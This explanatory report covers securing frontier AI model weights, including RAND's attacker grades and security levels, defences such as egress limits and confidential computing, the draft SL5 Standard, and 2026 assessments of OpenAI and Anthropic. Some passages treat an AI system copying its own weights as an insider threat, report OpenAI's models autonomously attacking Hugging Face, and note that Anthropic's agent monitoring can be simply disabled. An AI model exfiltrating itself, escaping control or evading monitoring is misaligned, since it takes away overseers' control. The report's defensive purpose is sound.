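# Protecting frontier AI model weights, and the risks of sharing security practices between labs

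## Model weights, their likely thieves and the levels of protection

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and coding agents, uses these numbers in a long series of multiplications and additions that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are useful. The developer then saves them as files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier labs, the companies that develop models at or near the leading edge of capability, therefore have strong reasons to guard their weights. They also have to decide how much to tell one another, governments and the public about their defences, since this information can help thieves as well as other defenders.

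Weight files are large because a model has so many weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights at two bytes each, which comes to 350 gigabytes. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. A model's answer depends on all of its layers, so anyone who runs it needs the complete set of weights. This helps the defender somewhat, because there is one large object to watch. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a lab can isolate as a single digital object, with the research ideas behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads and can leak in a conversation.

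Customers expect a lab's model to answer over the internet at any hour, so the lab has to keep working copies of the weights on machines that take requests from outside. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, the lab's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

### What a thief gains and still needs

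Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. A thief who steals the weights avoids that cost and, according to RAND, needs only two other things: computing power for inference (running the finished model) and the model's architecture (how the weights fit together). RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and generates. Architecture is harder to keep secret than weights, because an engineer can remember it and many staff need it for their work. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

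Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, noted in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024) as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that the weights do not always reveal the whole architecture and that a thief needs some skill in machine learning. Nevo called these obstacles "fairly small potatoes" compared with the work of producing the weights. The price per token understates the cost of getting started, because just loading a terabyte of weights fills the memory of several top-end AI chips. An amateur might struggle to run the stolen model but could pass the weights on to a state or a large company, which would not have that difficulty.

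Theft also removes the lab's control over how the model is used, which matters as much as what the thief saves. A lab can monitor the requests that customers send to its service, but not a copy that runs elsewhere. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a short further round of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the thief also has no reputation, licence or customer base to protect. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, copies abilities without copying any weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US agencies accuse China-based companies of distillation.

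Better models can make stolen weights outdated within months, but according to Nevo this reduces only some of the risks from theft. A model's age matters in competition between countries, although a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If somebody wants to use a stolen model to do something terrible, it remains just as capable of harm after the lab has a newer one.

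### Two leaks and no recall

Meta released its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 under a non-commercial licence to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March somebody uploaded the weights as a torrent, which let users share them directly between their computers, and a link appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where people share models and code. Both complied, but copies remained on private machines. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive that such a model, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". Senator Josh Hawley's office released the letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

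The French company Mistral had a similar experience in January 2024, when an unknown user posted a strong model on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The files were a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model, and another user soon posted a version without the compression. A watermark might help an owner trace a leaked copy, but not recover it. Mensch does not seem to have tried to recover this one, and a comment under his name only suggested that the poster "might consider attribution".

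Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in. Mistral's model leaked through a customer, and Meta had already given LLaMA to outside researchers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was still no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights by December 2025. But thefts may have happened without becoming public. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public, and a state that stole a model would have every reason to keep it secret rather than post it on a forum.

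The loss of stolen model weights would be permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, starts from the fact that nobody can recall them afterwards, and the same is true of stolen weights. A copy is as good as the original, making another takes almost no effort, and the owner has no way to learn how many exist. A lab can change a stolen password but can do nothing equivalent for weights, so nearly all of the protection has to come before the theft.

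### RAND's grades of attacker and levels of security

By 2024 several labs had promised to match their security to the dangers of their models but had not yet specified which measures would do so. RAND wanted a shared vocabulary that would let outsiders, especially policymakers, judge what a lab's security measures achieve. It interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats (theft or sabotage by someone with legitimate access).

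The team compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, from the interviews and the published literature. It included a method if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases. The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each of five grades of attacker. RAND calls these grades operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5. It introduces each protective measure at the lowest level whose corresponding attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against.

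| Grade | The attacker | The matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with limited expertise spends several days and up to $1,000. | SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts. |
| OC2 | One capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000, using tools already to hand. | SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals. |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider acts with fewer means but real access. | SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders. |
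| OC4 | A hundred specialists from several professions spend a year and up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover. | SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations. |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades. | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

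The definitions are hedged, more heavily at the top. The attacker's budget rises unevenly, tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND treats the grades as thresholds along a continuum, and each includes all the capacities of those below it. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5, so a lab short of SL4 is exposed to those states' routine operations. Recent reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

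RAND puts a disgruntled employee and a crime syndicate in the same category, OC3, because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation that shows why insiders rank so high. In it, 50 employees can read the full weights, and the lab is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so even a group chosen this carefully is more likely than not to contain a leaker.

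Other researchers quickly adopted the vocabulary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to help a system move from SL3 to SL4, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out detailed requirements for the top level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, rename the levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research ideas. RAND describes its lists of measures for each level as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a statement that a lab "is at SL3" reflects somebody's judgement.

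### The ways in, and where the experts disagreed

RAND sorts the 38 methods into nine categories. Four are familiar from computer security: running unauthorised code on a lab's machines, often through a software flaw; taking over the credentials of people who have access; breaking the access control system; and bypassing it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights in a less secure place. A fifth category covers attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and trying to reconstruct a model from its answers.

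The other four go beyond ordinary hacking. Spies can tap communications, get into networks that have no internet connection, or use side channels, inferring secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power use or the time it takes to do a calculation. Physical attacks on the building range from planting a device to an armed raid. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion and placing a recruit on the staff. A supply chain attack targets a company whose products the lab uses. Nevo's example was the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a backdoor in one software company's updates, which 18,000 organisations installed, and then picked more than 200 of them for closer attention. The operation went unnoticed for about 14 months.

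These routes are largely independent, so strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. For example, excellent software security does little to stop an attacker who bribes a guard. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond any attacker up to OC3 but within reach of states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered them.

The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and the weaker attackers. They also agreed that insiders are a serious danger and that nobody knows how well the AI-specific attacks work. Their views differed on physical intrusion, supply chains, human intelligence, signal interception and what states can do. They disagreed sharply about side channels and about whether some attackers have a steady supply of zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed).

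The experts were split in the same way over the security levels. They broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over some details of SL3. At the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought protection was impossible unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's scores are a rough centre of these opinions, so the figures for OC4 and OC5 are less reliable than those for OC1 to OC3. Part of the reason must be that most evidence on state operations is secret and only six of the interviewees came from government.

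### Five kinds of security information

Those who defend weights know different things, and some of what they know is dangerous to share. RAND itself accepts that labs hold security information that they cannot responsibly share with outsiders. The five categories below run from the least sensitive security information to the most. They are a convenience and have no official standing.

General principles come first. "Let as few people as possible read the weights" is an example, and it tells a thief nothing new.

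Control specifications describe what a defence must do, without reference to any one lab. For example, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that hold the weights and run only approved code. Each enclave must sit within a single facility and limit how much data can leave it over the network.

The next level up is a lab's actual configuration, which includes the building that houses the enclave, the exact limit, whose equipment enforces it, and which staff can approve an exception. Two labs could follow the same specification and differ on all of these points.

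Incident reports describe what went wrong in a particular case. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Such reports can warn other companies, but they may also reveal how a system is built and how long its owner took to notice an intruder.

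Unfixed vulnerabilities are the most sensitive because they are specific flaws that an attacker can use at once. Attackers had reportedly exploited Heartbleed, a bug in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, for months before its disclosure in 2014, and many systems remained vulnerable long after a fix existed. Even reporting flaws to the right people carries a risk. Nevo pointed out that a capable attacker can break into the channels researchers use to report them and then receive a continuous stream of new ones.

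The order of the five kinds is not strict. An account of an old incident whose vulnerabilities have all been fixed may be safer to publish than a current network plan, while a report that describes an unfixed vulnerability is as dangerous to share as the vulnerability itself. The first three kinds concern security practices, meaning ways of defending a system, and much of the argument about sharing is over whether these should be kept as secret as flaws. The question for each of the five kinds is whether to share it with the public, share it only with the admitted members of a closed body, or keep it within the lab that holds it.

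## How a lab keeps its weights from being copied

To copy a frontier model's weights, a thief usually has to get past people first, then accounts, software and hardware. This section covers the defences in that order, ending with the data centre's physical security, although a thief who breaks into the building meets that first. A lab needs several defences because any one can fail. RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and a layer counts as independent only if the lab believes it would hold after all the others had failed. The number rises because a state may have dozens of zero-days and can use them to break one piece of software after another.

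### Staff and suppliers

Vetting aims to keep out people who would steal the weights or could be bribed or blackmailed into stealing them. Investigators look at an applicant's debts, foreign contacts, criminal record and work history. They also have to repeat the checks, since a reliable recruit can run into money trouble later. At SL3, RAND recommends that a lab check every employee's background and screen anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. It also recommends that staff report suspicious behaviour, citing a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

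Strict vetting makes hiring harder and research slower. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) called US government clearances too slow for AI companies. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and some may be impossible to replace. Intelligence agencies also divide information so that each person sees only a part, but Thiergart thought this would reduce a lab's productivity too much. *AI Security Priorities* adds that very strict rules can put off talented applicants and leave a lab dependent on the few people it has cleared.

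Vetting is weakest against a candidate whom an intelligence service has prepared for the job. RAND's examples include Kim Philby, who rose high in British intelligence while working for the Soviet Union. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also treats an AI system that tries to copy its own weights as a form of insider threat, which background checks can't address.

Thieves can also reach a lab's weights through its suppliers. RAND's rule is that any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the lab itself. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to such a failure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors at data-labelling firms, which prepare training examples, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests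 to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of it and closed it the same day. Nobody took any weights. An API key gives its holder a model's answers but not its files, and several of the defences below are meant to stop people who can get the answers from reaching the files.

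### Access, approval and copies

Once a thief has got into the company or logged in as an employee, the access control system still limits what each account may do with the weights. Passwords are a weak basis for this system, even with a second login step. Criminals can reportedly pay $400 a month for a phishing service that gets round common two-step logins. RAND therefore asks for physical security keys from SL2 upwards, which staff must use again for each sensitive action or after a short interval such as 60 seconds. A key helps less if the attacker already controls a logged-in employee's computer. The break-in at LastPass, a password manager company, began on an employee's personal computer, where a media program still had a flaw that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

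Two-person approval defends against both dishonest insiders and hijacked accounts, since neither can act alone. At security level 3 (SL3), RAND requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code. Several people, including a key executive, must approve any new full copy of the weights. RAND would also allow no more than 50 people to work directly with the weights, on an isolated network, and no more than 20 to make copies.

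Nevo's example of 50 insiders, with a 64% chance of at least one leaker, illustrates how much these two rules help together. If a theft needs two leakers, the chance that the group contains them falls to about 26%, and reducing the group to 20 people lowers it to about 6%. The two leakers would also have to find each other. But these estimates assume that people decide independently, which would not be true if a state set out to recruit two employees.

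Approval also fails if somebody can skip it, for example by using an emergency option to force a change through. An intruder who has taken over two employees' computers can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code around the weights takes effect, so that others have time to notice and object. These controls make researchers wait for reviewers and may also delay urgent repairs.

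None of this helps if another copy of the weights is stored somewhere less secure. RAND's SL2 measures keep weights on servers and off laptops, and its SL3 measures allow them in only a few centrally managed locations. But Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Encryption protects a stored copy from someone who steals the disk, but the lab has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

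When a lab restricts copying of its weights, researchers can no longer freely copy a model to another machine to try something out. The lab still has to run many copies for its public service, and people make mistakes with stored files. In a 2023 incident listed by RAND, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens the file, but many experts think such decoys are ineffective.

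### Interfaces and approved code

Most people who work with a model need to get answers from it or change how it behaves, and they can do both without reading the weights. From SL3 upwards, RAND would put restrictive software between the weights and everyone who uses them, including authorised staff. This stops the simplest insider theft, in which someone with legitimate access copies the file.

The most restrictive interface offers only a few functions that the security team has checked. For the public service, a function takes text and returns text. For fine-tuning, one function takes numerical input and returns the output of the model's final layer. The researcher measures how far this output is from the desired output and sends back an error signal, which another function passes backwards through the model. This lets the researcher fine-tune the model without seeing its weights.

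Such functions are easy to get wrong. Even a function that returns one weight per request lets a thief copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. A researcher who is allowed to choose any formula for scoring the model's errors can also extract the weights from the scores. Checked functions restrict honest work too, because much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights.

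For more flexible research, RAND suggests letting people run any code they like on a machine that returns very little data, such as 1 gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, copying 500 gigabytes of weights through one account would take about 42 years, but a thief who controlled all 50 could do it in ten months. If fully used, these allowances would also far exceed the total limit RAND gives as an example, which is 1% of the size of the weights per year. For work that needs complete freedom, RAND proposes a room with an isolated network, where people can do anything with the weights but cannot bring in or take out a storage device. Such a room is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

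An approved-code list, or allowlist, prevents a machine from running any code that the lab has not reviewed and added to the list. This blocks most malicious software, including programs brought in by an intruder who has already gained access to the machine. RAND introduces strict lists at SL4 and expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because each depends on so many other pieces of software. A lab would have to put great effort into securing these platforms or build its own.

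The *SL5 Standard* sets stricter rules for machines that hold weights. Code must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs on these machines, and they can't have interactive tools that let researchers write a few lines of code and see the result immediately. Researchers run quick experiments elsewhere on the network.

An allowlist fails if a malicious program gets onto it, for instance through an approved supplier's update. A thief may also be able to misuse programs that belong on the list. In what the standard calls a composition attack, the attacker combines small, permitted operations to send out the weights. To prevent this, the chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or the lab could merge many small operations into a few larger ones that it has verified in combination. The drafters do not yet know whether either defense would work for all the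 jobs a lab needs to run.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft, and it applies equally to a foreign spy and an AI system trying to copy itself.

A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. Copying it out over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days.

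But a thief may not need all 16 trillion bits. Many models that use 16 bits for each weight still work fairly well after the weights are rounded to 4 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Some models consist of many specialised parts, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might already give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the real one. Its example of a limit for SL4 is 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 100 gigabytes for this model.

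| What the thief takes | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 gigabytes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| A copy at a quarter of the size | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| A copy at a tenth of the size | 27 minutes | 19 days | 2 years |

A limit of 1 megabit per second is about 40 times looser than RAND's example. Since frontier models can become outdated within months, a transfer that takes 185 days might be slow enough to make a theft pointless for a competitor, while one that takes 19 days would not be. The delay also gives the lab time to detect and stop the transfer.

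The cap on outgoing data has to surround the machines that hold the weights, because the public service sends out large volumes by design. Suppose 100,000 people are using a model at once and each receives 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token. The text alone comes to 160 megabits per second, and a thief with that much capacity could remove the full model in 28 hours. A cap around the whole service tight enough to stop the thief would shut out nearly all customers. Web pages, images and account data do not have to come from the machines with the weights, so a lab can serve them from other machines and let only the model's answers cross the boundary around the weights.

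Even those answers can exceed the limit. A limit of 100 gigabytes a year lets through about 800 tokens per second, enough for 16 of those users. A lab could raise the limit or run many separate groups of machines with a limit on each, but an intruder who got into ten groups could copy a different tenth of the model from each. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The case for a limit looks stronger for models that a lab uses only internally, because the lab can control how much output it needs.

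Software can enforce the cap by counting the data and cutting off the connection, but an intruder who controls that software can raise it. From SL4 up, RAND recommends enforcing the cap in hardware, for example with a cable that cannot carry more. Either kind of cap would stop working if much smaller models became dangerous, because a small file can leave through a slow connection.

### Confidential computing

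All of these measures leave the weights unencrypted in memory while the model runs, so an administrator, or an intruder with administrator privileges, may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read.

The chip first uses a secret key built in by the manufacturer to prove its identity and what software it is running. This proof is called attestation. If it is valid, the chip receives the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the protected area. RAND adds that the decryption key should never leave that area and that only signed and audited code should run there. This code may return the model's answers but never the weights or the key. Even someone with full control of the surrounding machine would then see only encrypted data.

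The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big step for weight security, although the technology was not yet ready for production. Chips with such features are now on sale, but the weights are only as safe as the ordinary processor in the same machine. According to the *SL5 Standard*, Blackwell chips from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rely on a protected environment in that processor to isolate their memory and check their code.

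Commercial designs for confidential computing do not protect against physical attacks. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, manufacturers deliberately gave up this protection to keep the slowdown very low. A lab that rents such chips must still trust the cloud provider to keep attackers away from the hardware. To make the model fast, common software places the weights in memory in large unbroken blocks, leaves them there and reads them in a predictable order. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that this makes the memory a convenient target, and proposes splitting up and shuffling the blocks so that a raw copy would be harder to use. The paper offers this as an addition to confidential computing, which works well only if the whole environment supports it.

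The main drawback for engineers is that they can no longer see inside the running system either. *AI Security Priorities* lists monitoring, investigating incidents, and managing keys for large numbers of chips among the obstacles to wider use. Chips from different makers also lack a common form of attestation. Most work so far covers running finished models, with less attention to training and research, where staff handle the same weights.

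In the agenda's view, today's designs cannot be enough against the strongest states, because a protected environment depends on dozens of components and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The agenda proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that would hold the weights and do all the computing itself, with no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. The target is to slow the model by less than 10%. Leading firms estimate that making such hardware resist tampering by a state would take between 18 months and four years. Even then, the module would not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

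### Physical protection

Current chips do not resist attackers who have physical access to them, so labs need walls and guards to stop people from stealing a machine, attaching a device to it or measuring its emissions from nearby. RAND's examples of such attacks include masked thieves who raided a Chicago data centre in 2007.

At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked or guarded entrances between any public space and the servers. Staff should search the building for intruders as often as every hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. At SL4, nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines that hold the weights, and those machines need a room of their own. RAND suspects that ordinary cloud services cannot offer this. SL5 adds several armed guards and frequent inspections for drilled holes and replaced cables. It also forbids anyone, however trusted, from working on the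 system alone.

Guards can take bribes, and a visitor can hide a very small device. For researchers, the bigger problem is distance from the data centre. It would be simplest for everyone who needs the weights to work there, but Thiergart said that getting a lab's best engineers to move to the desert would be extremely hard. The alternative is to build secure rooms at the lab's offices and connect them to the data centre, which gives an attacker more places to attack.

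### The SL5 Standard's design and its gaps

The *SL5 Standard* combines these defences into a single design. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its drafters want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. They expect it to be used first by a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, and so would gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it.

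The design puts everything on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside system and so hosts no public services. The network can link several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

This network contains the weight enclaves, where all work that needs the weights takes place, including training and fine-tuning. AI systems can run research experiments in the wider network under tight restrictions. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. A lab could stay below this limit by, for example, deleting the model's written reasoning and sending only the final answer. No network cable may connect one enclave directly to another. If a lab has to move more data than the limit allows, for example to copy a model to a second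 site, people must carry it on encrypted physical media.

The buildings follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, and wireless devices are banned. Shielding keeps in radio signals that a spy could use to infer what the machines are doing. The racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

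The standard also sorts staff positions into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone fills in a private version of the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and for the top two levels investigators also interview the person and their references. Obligations grow with each level. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, for example, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must always be there together.

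No chip on sale has all the desired security features, and a manufacturer has to design them in before production begins. Labs therefore need to negotiate with manufacturers years ahead, and suitable chips may still not arrive in time.

Staff vetting may also fall short. A private company can check only the records the law lets it see, and the drafters doubt that this is enough against a state. They suggest labs may need government help, through classified contracts or new laws. They have not worked out how to screen people from other countries to the same standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they have in mind. They also ask how much assurance it gives to have the lab's own security chief approve the secure rooms, compared with government approval.

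Training across several sites is even harder to fit into the design. The sites have to exchange updates throughout the training run, and an update can be as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, a single 2-terabyte exchange would take 185 days, as long as stealing the weights would. The drafters accept that such training may be impossible under their rules. They mention carrying updates between sites by hand once a day but call the idea speculative. Fast connections between enclaves would solve the problem only if encryption devices can keep out the most capable states, and the drafters leave open whether the devices can. They also don't specify how low the egress limit should be.

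### What labs report using

Labs have published some of their security measures. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 Standard, a set of safeguards for its more capable models, lists limits on outbound data, controls on system changes and on the software that runs on staff computers, and two-person authorisation. Anthropic describes these measures as protection against non-state attackers.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes an allowlist for programs and limits on outbound data, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of models that labs use internally. The allowlist is one of RAND's SL4 measures. The data limits fall short of SL4 because the company's network enforces them, and RAND requires hardware to do so at that level. An intruder who gained control of the network equipment might be able to raise the limits.

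Confidential computing is at an earlier stage. *AI Security Priorities* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each endorsed it for protecting advanced models, and that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to add it to their public services. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds some evidence that OpenAI is taking steps similar to Anthropic's on allowlists and egress limits, but OpenAI has published less about them.

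## How well the leading labs are protected in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. According to Faisal, the newspaper cited security reviews and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. If the rating is right, both companies can probably keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a state. Brianna Rosen, a former official of the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

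### The dispute over the ratings

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some merit, because many differences between levels are hard to see from outside. An outsider can't count the people who can copy the weights, or test whether one layer of defence would hold after another failed. But a reviewer without access may rate a company too high as well as too low, by crediting a control that works worse in practice than on paper or by missing one that the company doesn't disclose.

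Anthropic's own risk report, published on 14 August 2026, supports the reviews on the main point. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company designed its current protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states that combine several zero-days are out of scope, and Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop these attackers.

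SL3 includes protection against insiders, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it defends against falls short on that point, unless it means only the rare insider whom a state has trained or recruited. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it. Neither side suggests that Anthropic could hold off a determined state.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also places frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because outside reviewers probably draw on much of the same published material. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported a harsher assessment by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, which had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs and found some of the labs poorly protected against espionage. Gladstone did not use RAND's scale, so comparing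 the two assessments can't show how much the labs have improved.

### What the labs disclose about their limits

Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on access to its weights. Besides the outbound data limits, two-person approval and allowlist covered above, they include hardware security keys, checks on which devices may connect, a network divided into separate parts, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, a much looser rule than RAND's example of every 60 seconds, though the two may not cover the same actions.

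The public version of Anthropic's risk report redacts the caveats attached to six of the ten controls and does not identify the six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows the company to redact sensitive details from its risk reports. Outsiders can therefore learn what kinds of defence the company has, but not how completely any of them works.

Similarly, Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring of its own AI agents does not cover all use of them and that there are simple ways to disable it, but it left the specifics out of the public version. It said it wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data so that future models would not learn them. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

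Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing power from different providers, whose security varies, and each addition gives attackers another place to try. Models are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as Anthropic closes off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly and making distillation harder.

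In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic still applies only its ASL-3 protections although its models have become much more capable. One of them, an internal-only model that Anthropic calls Model 2, is somewhat stronger than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have improved its security measures without changing the ASL-3 label, but they are still meant to stop the same non-state attackers it named in May 2025.

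In August The Next Web noted that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. The reviews in the Financial Times concern only OpenAI and Anthropic, so for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI there are only general judgements, such as Anthropic's remark that no frontier developer can stop the strongest attackers. Anthropic presumably has no more access to its rivals' systems than RAND had to Anthropic's. The fact that a lab publishes little is not evidence that it is better or worse protected than Anthropic.

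To improve their security, companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, Rosen told the Financial Times, according to Mehta in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. These measures could slow their work on new models. Rosen also thinks the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the US government. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, put more of the responsibility on the companies. She said "the labs could do a lot more" and that the government should require it.

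### Break-ins and leaks since 2023

In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology, but not its model weights. OpenAI told its staff about the breach more than a year before The New York Times revealed it in July 2024. The Times reported that the hacker had read employees' discussions but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

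The contractors who obtained an API key to Anthropic's models in 2026 got further in one respect, because they could use Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. They had access to it for about two weeks, without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to The Next Web, the contractors did not reach customer data or the company's core networks.

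Thezvi's main worry about this case is distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they measurably improve another model. Collecting that many in two weeks would take about 700 a day, which a simple program with an API key could manage, so the short time does not rule out distillation. However, Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the overall risk low.

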